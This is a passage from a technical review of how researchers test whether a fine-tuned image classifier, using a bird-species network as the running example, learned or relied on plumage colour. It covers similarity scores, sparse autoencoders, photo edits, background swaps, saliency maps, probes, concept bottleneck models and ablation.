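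CKA can easily miss a new colour feature. Suppose a layer has one active channel, which responds to body shape and has a variance of 9. Fine-tuning leaves it alone and adds an unrelated channel for plumage colour with a variance of 1. The score is then

9² / (9 × √(9² + 1²)) ≈ 0.994

which looks like no change at all, although the colour channel is entirely new. A low score has the opposite drawback: it shows that the layer changed, but not whether the change has anything to do with colour.

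The research that led to these comparisons first measured accuracy. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two random halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the categories in B. If the copied layers work as well as layers trained on B, their features are general.

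The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped when more were copied. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy also fell when they copied three to six layers this way, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the retrained upper layers could not recover that adaptation. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole drop to features too specific to A. The lost adaptation between layers was the main cause in layers 3 to 5, and the features' specificity to A was the main cause in layers 6 and 7.

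They also observed that networks trained on photographs nearly always develop edge detectors and blobs of colour in the first layer, whatever the dataset or task. A colour-selective channel in the first layer of a fine-tuned bird network is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything from birds. The effects of pretraining can also persist through fine-tuning. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained all their layers on B for 450,000 steps were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on B. Longer training did not explain the difference, because control networks trained for just as long did not improve in the same way.

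*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared activations directly, using photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Its measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), looks for combinations of channels in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. The low layers of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 stayed similar to their ImageNet versions. But when a ResNet-50 was trained from random weights, its low layers also stayed similar to their starting point, even though they had no learned features to reuse. Large networks change less during training, so this similarity does not prove that the fine-tuned network reused its ImageNet features.

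The fair test of feature reuse is whether a pretrained layer stays closer to its starting weights than a randomly initialised layer does to its own. By that test, reuse was mostly limited to the lowest two stages. Raghu and colleagues also gave a network random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as the pretrained ones. This destroys every pretrained feature, but the network still learned faster than with ordinary random weights, so faster training doesn't prove that features were reused.

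Neyshabur and colleagues found something similar by cutting the new task's images into blocks and shuffling them, which breaks up shapes but keeps the pixels' colours. The smaller the blocks, the less pretraining helped accuracy on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the network reuses features for shapes. But pretrained networks learned faster even with every pixel shuffled.

They also measured CKA for ResNet-50 networks trained on chest X-rays:

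| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and its pretrained start | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned and trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Block 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Block 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Block 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.0003 |
| Block 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Two fine-tuned networks were more similar to each other than to the original ImageNet network, so both had moved away from the ImageNet weights and, to a fair extent, in the same direction. They had almost nothing in common with the network trained from scratch.

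Bird photographs are much closer to ImageNet than X-rays are, and paintings lie in between. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that the benefit of pretraining depends on the size of the new dataset, its similarity to ImageNet and the type of network. On the dataset most like ImageNet, every network reused features. Gonthier and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.77 between the ImageNet network and the one fine-tuned on 80,000 paintings, and about 0.9 after fine-tuning on either of two sets with fewer than 9,000. CUB is small and full of subjects that ImageNet already covers, so its layers may well change even less, though the result will vary with the step size and the length of training.

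### Old features with new connections

Sparse features allow a finer comparison than a single score per layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network. They then compared the features before and after adapting CLIP to 11 tasks. The adaptation method, MaPLe, leaves CLIP's weights fixed and learns a few extra inputs, called prompts, for its image and text networks.

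In each task, the prompts came from training on half of the classes. For each of these classes, Lim and colleagues counted the features that were highly active both before and after adaptation, those that dropped out and those that newly became highly active. These are the average counts per class for five of the tasks, with the accuracy on the same classes:

| Task | Stayed active | Dropped out | Newly active | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
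|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 | 88.1 |
| Pets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 | 75.2 |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

Accuracy on the flowers rose by almost 32 points, while the most active features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. In the formula for the species score, the activations a(k) stay much the same while the weights w(s,k) change. A feature for yellow petals might be just as active as before, but now count towards the correct flower. Accuracy on the flower classes left out of the training fell from 69.3% to 68.4%, as one might expect if the new connections help only with the trained classes.

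Satellite images were the exception, with about four newly active features per class. These images look less like CLIP's usual subjects than flowers or pets do, so the old features may not have suited them as well.

If a bird network adapts as the flower network did, the use claim is true but the acquisition claim is false. The network already responded to plumage colour before fine-tuning, and during fine-tuning it learned to use that colour to name species. A picture of the feature would look the same before and after, and the change would be visible only in the connections.

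However, the experiment could hardly have found entirely new features. The weights stayed frozen, and Lim and colleagues chose this form of adaptation so that one sparse autoencoder would fit both versions. The autoencoder learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it had no entry for any feature the original lacked. The researchers leave full fine-tuning to future work.

### When all the weights can change

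Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested this on ImageNet. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP image network, fine-tuned the whole image network, and applied the autoencoder's dictionary to the fine-tuned network's activations. They did the same for two gentler fine-tuning methods, one that averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and one that penalises any change in the activations during training.

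| Network | CKA with the original | Variance left unexplained by the old dictionary | Share of old features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Change penalised | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary's unexplained variance was above 1, which means that its reconstructions were worse than a list of zeros. Lim and colleagues' result therefore doesn't hold for full fine-tuning, which is how most researchers adapt a bird network.

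Morelli and colleagues say that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts, but their figures do not support so strong a claim. If fine-tuning had only rotated the activations, every concept could have survived in a new direction that the old dictionary cannot detect. CKA is unaffected by rotations, and it fell to 0.40, so fine-tuning did much more than rotate the activations. But when a dictionary fits this badly, the features it finds are unreliable, so 0.19 is not a trustworthy measure of how many concepts survived.

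The last row confirms the weakness of CKA in a real network, where the score was 1.00 to two decimal places even though a third of the features had changed.

Morelli and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that penalises any feature that was inactive for the same photograph in the original network. This pushes the network to strengthen or weaken the features it already has. The method matched or exceeded the best existing ones on ImageNet and altered versions of it. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a network has acquired new features, since one that mostly reuses its old features can do just as well.

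It is unclear how far an ordinary network's weights move from their starting values when it is fine-tuned on CUB. ImageNet has about 200 times as many training photographs, so training on it can take many more steps away from those values.

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version of the network would avoid an outdated dictionary, but two runs can give different features even for the same network. A crosscoder deals with this by training on both versions at once, using one shared list of sparse features to describe each input and a separate decoder for each version. Its features fall into three groups: shared, found only before fine-tuning, and found only after. A plumage feature in the last group would be unusually direct evidence that the network learned it during fine-tuning. *DriftScope* (2026) describes the method and notes that the crosscoder's inventors applied it to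 language models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive stages of training, and warns against treating those features as the truth about the network.

### Networks fine-tuned on species

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers and a ResNet-50 on the 200 bird species in CUB. They gave the units in each layer a one-word name before and after fine-tuning. An automatic method chose the names from the 20,000 most common English words, based on the units' responses to about 113,000 photographs, not just of birds.

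In the pretrained transformers, colours were the most common kind of unit name in the first layer, where one network had 19 units named "green", but they were rare in the last. Fine-tuning on birds or blood cells generally reduced the number of different names and shifted them towards subjects relevant to the task. For plumage, this means that the early colour units again existed before the training on birds. The scarcity of colour names in the last layer is weaker evidence, because each unit gets only one word. A unit that responds to birds might be named "bird" both before and after fine-tuning makes it sensitive to blue ones.

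*Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) looks for groups of photographs that one network places close together and another does not. It compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, using four kinds of maple. Only the fine-tuned version had well-separated groups for two of the species, including one for Red Maple leaves in autumn colours. The original CLIP did not mix up the photographs in these groups but grouped them less tightly, and the paper suggests that it may sort them by something else, such as colour. If it does sort them by colour, CLIP already responded to colour before fine-tuning, which added a grouping by species that happens to contain red leaves. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned network's group of red leaves could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had taught the network to respond to colour.

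*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) fine-tuned transformers on the bird dataset NABirds and compared the visual concepts in their layers. Two networks with the same pretraining but different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, and two with different pretraining methods had 0.80. The overall relationship between the networks was stable, but individual concepts changed with the seed. A plumage feature that appears only after fine-tuning could therefore depend on the seed, which can be checked by fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times with different seeds and looking for the feature in each.

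## Testing the network with altered photographs

A network that responds more strongly to blue birds after fine-tuning may have learned to respond to the colour, or to something else that blue birds share, such as a short beak or an open perch. Researchers can test which it is by changing one property of a photograph and running the network again. If the species score falls when only the plumage changes colour, the decision depended on that colour in that photograph. Changing only the plumage is hard, because nearly every edit alters something else too.

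### Blue or grey plumage, sky or branches

Suppose a researcher has a photograph of an Indigo Bunting among branches and makes three altered versions. One has grey plumage, one has sky behind the bird, and one has both. The network gives these scores for Indigo Bunting:

| Plumage | Branches | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 8 | 9 |
| Grey | 2 | 6 |

The effect of the plumage is the difference between the rows: 8 − 2 = 6 among branches and 9 − 6 = 3 against the sky, or 4.5 on average. The effect of the background is the difference between the columns: 9 − 8 = 1 for the blue bird and 6 − 2 = 4 for the grey one, or 2.5 on average. The interaction measures how much one effect depends on the other:

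(9 − 6) − (8 − 2) = −3

If the interaction were zero, the two effects would add together. Here it is negative, so the blue sky partly makes up for the missing blue plumage, as it would in a network with a crude filter for blue.

Unaltered photographs may not allow this calculation. If a dataset contains only blue birds against the sky and grey birds among branches, the researcher can compare only the 9 with the 2. The gap of 7 could be 6 points for plumage and 1 for sky, or 3 for plumage and 4 for sky, depending on which is changed first.

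Scores also provide more information than the predicted species alone. Suppose the closest rival species scores 5 in all four versions. The network then misidentifies the grey bird among branches, where the correct species scores 2, but identifies it against the sky, where the correct species scores 6. Someone who tested only the sky version and looked only at the predicted species would conclude that colour doesn't matter, although removing it lowered the score by 3 points. In a real network the rival's score would change too, so it is better to record the gap between the two scores.

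If the program cuts the bird out to change the background, it should also cut the bird out of the unaltered photograph and paste it back in the same place, so that all four versions have the same faint seams.

### Photographs without colour

The simplest alteration is to convert the test photographs to greyscale. If accuracy stays the same, the network doesn't need colour to classify them. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the conversion also changes the background, and a network trained on colour photographs may do badly on grey ones just because they are unfamiliar.

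Converting a photograph to greyscale can erase markings. On an Amazon parrot, a red patch might have red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the green feathers around it values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the grey value is the average of the three, both become 0.4, and the network loses the patch's shape and position along with its colour.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, split each photograph into three versions instead. They first cut out the object. The shape version keeps its outline and estimated depth, the texture version consists of four greyscale patches from inside it, and the colour version is a scrambled picture without recognisable shapes. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version, froze all three networks and trained a small network to name the object from their combined outputs. The contribution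 of colour to a decision is then

contribution = max(0, Σ V × ∂p/∂V)

where V holds the outputs of the colour network and p is the probability of the class. The same formula gives the contributions of shape and texture.

Colour came out as the most important of the three for CUB as a whole. Ge and colleagues find this reasonable, since birds have similar shapes and all have feathers. But the shares, given here in percent, vary enormously between species:

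| Species | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky Warbler | 99.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cape May Warbler | 98.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Bewick's Wren | 33.8 | 44.8 | 21.3 |
| American Pipit | 20.4 | 6.8 | 72.7 |

These are extreme cases, taken from a list of the three species with the highest share for each property. They are still a good reason to doubt any claim that a network uses colour for "birds" in general.

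The percentages depend partly on how the three networks are combined. For a set of ImageNet classes that people would expect to recognise by colour, colour's share was 70% with the usual method and 95% with a simpler one, although the order of the three properties stayed the same. A property can also have a large share without being indispensable. In a set of classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, shape's share was 47%, but leaving it out lowered accuracy only from 95% to 86%.

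The colour version may also contain some texture. To make it, Ge and colleagues describe the picture as a set of waves, as MACO does, then randomise the waves' positions but keep their strengths. The result still reflects how much fine detail the plumage had, which differs between finely barred and plain feathers.

An ordinary fine-tuned network doesn't have three separate parts for shape, texture and colour. The study measures which properties of the CUB photographs are useful for naming the species. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same photographs could rely on a different mixture of these properties.

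### Recolouring only the plumage

To find out what a network relies on, researchers can recolour the bird and leave the rest of the photograph alone. Image editors that follow written instructions have made this easy. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) used an instruction for CUB to turn the plumage bright blue while keeping the species, pose, body shape, texture, background and lighting the same. For many birds, this is contradictory because colour defines the species, and the editor might resolve the conflict by giving the blue bird a bunting's beak.

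The edit therefore needs checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for edits by programs such as FLUX.2. One network finds the object named in the instruction, another marks its exact outline, and the edit passes if enough has changed inside the outline and little outside it. This would catch a program that also turned the leaves blue, but not one that smoothed away the barring while recolouring the wing, because that change lies inside the outline.

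People can check what the outline test misses. *SUB* (2025) uses generated pictures of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a European Goldfinch with a black crown or a Downy Woodpecker with a red breast. Human checkers judged whether the new attribute was present and whether the bird still looked like the original species.

Even a flawless edit can produce a bird that doesn't exist. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), which scores edited pictures with a classifier, says that its edited birds do not reflect realistic species, though they can help identify which features matter. A grey Indigo Bunting with a male's glossy texture may get a low score because the combination is unlike the network's training photographs. To check, the researcher can make control edits, such as recolouring the same bird a slightly different blue or recolouring the branch, and see whether the score falls just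 as far.

Editing one species to look like another is more convincing than removing a marking, because the result resembles a species the network was trained to recognise. When the red spots were removed from a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird, a transformer that classifies birds no longer identified the species correctly, but the cause might have been either the missing marking or damage from the edit. When a Baltimore Oriole's belly was recoloured to look like an Orchard Oriole's, the transformer classified the bird as an Orchard Oriole. Damage alone would be unlikely to produce that particular answer out of 200. However, these are only two photographs, chosen as illustrations.

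Editing a photograph can also test what attention maps suggest. *PROMPT-CAM* (2025) ranks a bird classifier's attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) by making them uniform one at a time until the prediction changes. For most CUB species, about four heads are critical. For the Cardinal, one of the top two heads covers the black stripe near the beak and the other covers the red breast. Recolouring the breast would test whether the latter head responds to the red or to something else about the breast.

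The right edit to a photograph depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. For the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, the edit would have to change the size of the beak, the only part that *Machine Learning from Explanations* marks in its explanations for the pair.

### Swapping the background

Swapping backgrounds tests whether a network relies on the background, the most familiar kind of shortcut cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose. They combined birds from CUB with backgrounds from a collection of place photographs, and reduced the 200 species to two labels, "waterbird" and "landbird". In the 4,795 training pictures, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

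A network that relies on the background can do very well on such data. If it named every waterbird on land wrongly and everything else correctly, its accuracy would still be 98.8% on pictures mixed in the same proportions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
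|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Group DRO trains the network to reduce the error of the group that currently has the highest error, rather than the overall average error. The two networks trained with early stopping differ by less than one point in average accuracy but by 79 points in worst-group accuracy, so someone who saw only the averages would probably choose the wrong one.

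Group DRO requires a group label for each training picture, so it is useful only against a cue that someone has already identified.

The average also depends on the mixture of test pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.1% when the groups were weighted as in the training set, 88.1% when all four were weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. The weighting matters because the standard test set is imbalanced differently from the training set, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out. Some of the labels also needed correcting, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results for a corrected version of the data and for a version with a shifted mixture of species.

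Fine-tuning on Waterbirds can make a network depend heavily on the background, but Sagawa and colleagues built the correlation between bird and background into that dataset. In CUB, the background may be a much weaker guide to the species. Measuring its effect there requires swapping the backgrounds of CUB test photographs and testing the network fine-tuned on CUB with the altered images.

Swapping the background also gives the bird an artificial edge and may leave it with mismatched lighting, such as forest light on a bird that now sits on open water. Pasting the bird onto another background of the same kind provides a control for both. If the score falls only when land replaces water, the artificial edge is not the cause. Even then, the test only checks whether the network relies on the background, so a network that passes could be using the bird's colour, beak or posture.

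### Changing the light

A blue bird looks blue to a person at noon and in the shade, though the pixel values differ greatly. Altering the light in a photograph tests whether the network also detects blue under both conditions. Halving all three colour values imitates shade, while raising red and lowering blue imitates evening sun. The filter for blue with a bias of −0.45, described earlier, would fail the shade test because it missed the wing in half the light.

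The alteration affects the whole photograph, so a drop in accuracy like the one Wu and colleagues measured has many possible causes. Comparing species can narrow them down. If evening light reduces accuracy much more for blue and yellow birds than for grey and brown ones, plumage colour is a likely cause. If it reduces accuracy equally for all species, the problem may be contrast or the background. Steady accuracy is also ambiguous, because a network that ignores colour and relies on shape would stay accurate too.

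### Birds with removable parts

Edits are less of a problem if the network has seen similar ones in training. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) achieved this in *FunnyBirds* by drawing their own birds. Each of their 50 invented species is a computer model that combines one of 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings on the same body. A program can redraw any picture without the beak and leave every other part in place.

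Half of the 50,000 training pictures had up to five parts randomly removed, and every species that matched the remaining parts counted as a correct answer. The networks were therefore trained on birds with missing parts, such as a beak. The pictures also vary in background, viewpoint and lighting.

The drop in the species score after removing a part gives its true importance, at least approximately. Hesse and colleagues used these drops to grade heat maps and other explanations on the 500 test pictures. They added up each map's values within every part, ranked the parts, and compared the ranking with that of the true drops:

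score = 1/2 + ρ/2

Here ρ is the average rank correlation, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means none. If a map swaps the two most important of the five parts and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. These are some of the results:

| Explanation | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.55 |
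| BagNet's own map | BagNet | 0.76 |
| ProtoPNet's prototypes | ResNet-50 | 0.24 |

Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50, a combination that papers on fine-tuned networks often use, ranked the parts hardly better than chance. ProtoPNet did worse than chance, and 26.3% of the patches it matched in the test pictures touched no part of the bird that could distinguish a species. Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not entirely fair, because each type needs its own conversion into scores for parts. That doesn't explain Grad-CAM's low score on the ResNet-50, since Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on VGG-16 with the same conversion.

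They also assume that each part acts on its own. This assumption can fail here as it does in the table of plumage and sky. If either the wings or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing one of them may barely change the score.

Removing a wing removes both its colour and its shape. The rendering program could instead draw the same wing in another colour, which would make a cleaner recolouring test than any edited photograph. However, the rendered birds look like cartoons, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing explanations on natural photographs too.

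### Cues that nobody suspects

An investigator has to suspect that the network relies on the background before thinking to swap it. In principle, a heat map could reveal a cue that the investigator has not thought of, which is one of the main reasons for making one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps do this in practice.

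The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network depended on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as dependent if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class with the cue. For a normal network, this share had to be below 10%.

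The heat maps usually highlighted a tag in the picture when the network depended on it, but they also did so when the network ignored the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used the similarity measure SSIM to compare the maps with an ideal one that marks only the tag. For plain gradient maps of dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 with a network that depended on the tag and 0.76 with a normal one, so someone relying on the map would have wrongly suspected the normal network. *Feature salience* (2026), a later paper, attributes what explanations highlight to how conspicuous a feature is, not to how informative it is for the task.

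Blur was even harder to detect, because none of the maps reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew it was there. A network's dependence on plumage colour could be similarly hard to detect, since colour, like blur, is spread over an area and has no outline of its own.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings:

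| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Dependent network, no warning | Dependent network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "tag". It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty network, and only after a warning. Without the warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so people noticed something. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well install a classifier with that rating.

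Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They rightly criticised the use of SSIM, since heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map in their test. Instead, they trained a classifier to classify explanations by whether they came from a dependent network. For each cue, they trained 100 dependent and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test, so guessing would be right half the time.

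With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. It did better with lists of influential training pictures, scoring 80% to 89%. For the square, it was right 84% of the time with heat maps even on pictures of the affected class that did not contain the square, where a person would see nothing suspicious.

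This shows that the maps can contain traces of an absent cue. It helps less with the practical problem, because the classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which depended on the cue it was meant to detect. Someone who audits a single bird network has no such collection, and could assemble one only for a cue they already suspect. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques that use the hidden information.

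Later work mostly tries to summarise many heat maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a cue can be hard to spot because its position changes from one photograph to the next. It divides each photograph into labelled segments, such as bird, branch and water, and lists the average heat-map value for each. Over thousands of photographs, a high value for "branch" would stand out wherever the branches are. The method found shortcut cues that affected accuracy so little that ordinary tests might miss them. It still requires a segment for the cue, and it would not distinguish a wing's colour from its shape.

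*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also masks the suspicious regions and checks whether the network's performance changes. It seems right to use heat maps to find candidate regions and masking to test them, since a heat map with too many false positives can still show which regions to edit.

### From a changed answer to a layer

Recolouring with proper controls gives direct evidence for the use claim, but only for the species and backgrounds tested. It can also settle the attribute claim if the researcher records a unit's response along with the species score. Suppose a unit responds at 5 to the blue bird, 0.5 to the grey one and 5 again when the background is changed. If the two versions of the bird are equally bright, the unit depends on the plumage's colour.

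To show that the network learned a feature during fine-tuning, researchers also need to run the same edited photographs through the pretrained network. How widely the result applies depends on how varied the photographs are. For example, testing a thousand recoloured male buntings doesn't show how the network handles the brown females.

These tests don't show where the network processes colour, because an edit changes the pixels and its effect then passes through every layer to the output. A network that combines "blue" and "wing" in a middle layer could give the same scores for all four versions of the bunting as one that keeps them separate until the final classifier.

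*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data, including Waterbirds, to estimate how much each layer contributed to the accuracy that shortcut learning loses on clean test pictures. In all four architectures, the effect was spread over the whole network rather than confined to one place. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the useful ones.

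DFR, one of the methods in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, keeps a network's trained layers and refits only the final classifier on data in which the four groups are balanced. On Waterbirds, its accuracy for the worst group was 90.7%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training. The layers evidently still represented the birds well enough to tell them apart, even though the original classifier gave too much weight to the background. A wrong answer after a background swap therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the bird's features. Finding the layers that matter requires intervening on the activations.

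## Removing or editing features inside the network

A probe can show that a layer encodes the colour of a bird's plumage, but the species decision may not depend on that colour, for example if the channel for blue has a weight of zero in the species score. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations that carry the colour and check whether the species score changes.

### Reading colour with a probe

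A typical probe for blue wings calculates

p = σ(v(1) × a(1) + v(2) × a(2) + … + v(n) × a(n) + c)

Here a(k) is the average of feature map k, v(k) is the probe's weight for it, and c is a constant. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights and constant but leaves the network unchanged.

The test of clothing photographs in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* looked up similar garments instead of training a probe. These are its full results, in percentages of correct answers for each block of the ResNet-50:

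| Block | Channels | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 90.0 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 256 | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 512 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 88.6 | 93.9 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

The network had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, not to name colours, but its first block, a single convolutional layer, was enough to identify the colour of 90% of the garments. This is weak evidence of learning, because even an untrained layer passes on much of a photograph's colour.

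The last block may still encode colour despite its lower figure. A lookup by similarity weights all channels equally, so differences between socks and shirts can outweigh a difference between red and orange. A trained probe could give the channels irrelevant to colour a weight of zero and might do much better.

Colour is harder to probe for in birds than in clothes, because a bird's species largely determines its colours. A probe for "blue wing" could score well by recognising Blue Jays and Indigo Buntings from any feature at all. One check is to train the probe on some species and test it on others. Another is to toss a coin for each species, label all its photographs "heads" or "tails", and train a second probe on those labels. If the first probe is right 90% of the time and the second 88%, the first may be doing little more than recognising species.

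### Networks that name attributes before the species

In a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the species from its attribute scores, a researcher can easily set the "blue wing" score to zero and see whether the predicted species changes. This tests whether the model uses wing colour, but only if the score depends on the wing's colour.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heat maps for individual attributes in concept bottleneck models trained on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods they tried for "leg colour" highlighted the leg. They add that existing heat-map methods may not suit this kind of model, which is a fair caution given how those methods can fail.

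In a second experiment, which used no heat maps, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays through one clinical attribute at a time. If a model passes on only the attribute, it should do about as well as a predictor given the attribute's true value. For one attribute, that predictor had a typical error of 0.80 grades. A model that learned the attribute separately from the grade had an error of 0.79. A model that learned both together had an error of only 0.47, so its single score must have carried extra information about the grade.

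Because a score is a continuous number, it can also carry information about the species. If "blue wing" scores 0.90 for Blue Jays and 0.95 for Indigo Buntings, both scores indicate "blue", but the difference distinguishes the two species. Setting the score to zero then removes the species information along with the colour.

Later work tested more directly where in the image concept bottleneck models find their evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (2024) examined the concern that these models exploit misleading correlations. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* summarises several such tests. In one, by Huang and colleagues, most attributes did not peak near the right body part with any of the eight base networks used. In another, by Raman and colleagues, hiding part of the photograph changed the accuracy of the attribute predictions by at most 3.5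 points, whether or not the hidden part was relevant.

The audit also shows why high accuracy on attributes can be a bad sign. These models usually learn from species-wide labels, which match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because a leg or a tail is often out of view. Standard models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. A model that reported only what the annotators saw would score about 82%, so the extra accuracy probably comes from recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

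To test this, the audit blurred parts of the bird and measured how far the attribute scores fell. It compared a model that scores each attribute from one small patch with a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each attribute an internal list of numbers as well as a visible score. The two models use different scales, so the columns of this table are not comparable with each other:

| Blurred area | Fall in score, local model (−1 to 1) | Fall in score, CEM (0 to 1) |
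|---|---|---|
| The part the attribute describes | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

In the local model, blurring an unrelated part had well over half the effect of blurring the right one. The CEM's scores hardly changed with either blur, although blurring the right part changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time. The scores alone would not have explained those changes.

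The CEM's decision also depends on more than the visible scores. The model named the species correctly 76.9% of the time, while a separate classifier that received only the scores was correct 69.7% of the time. The internal lists contain most of the missing information, so changing the score for "blue wing" can leave some of the evidence for a blue-winged species in place.

When the local model learned from the annotators' labels for each photograph, its peak for body attributes fell near the right place 46% of the time, compared with 18% when it learned from species-wide labels. Recolouring a bird would test colour more directly. *SUB* includes the Blue Jay among its reference birds and grey wings among its substitutions. A model that fills in the usual attributes of the species would still predict blue wings for a grey-winged jay.

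### Switching off a unit

An ordinary fine-tuned network has no layer of named attributes, so researchers edit its units instead. To ablate a channel, they set its whole feature map to zero, run the remaining layers and compare the new species scores with the old ones. In the last layer of a standard ResNet, they can calculate the effect from the score formula, because removing channel k lowers the score for species s by w(s,k) × a(k). For channels in earlier layers, they have to run the network.

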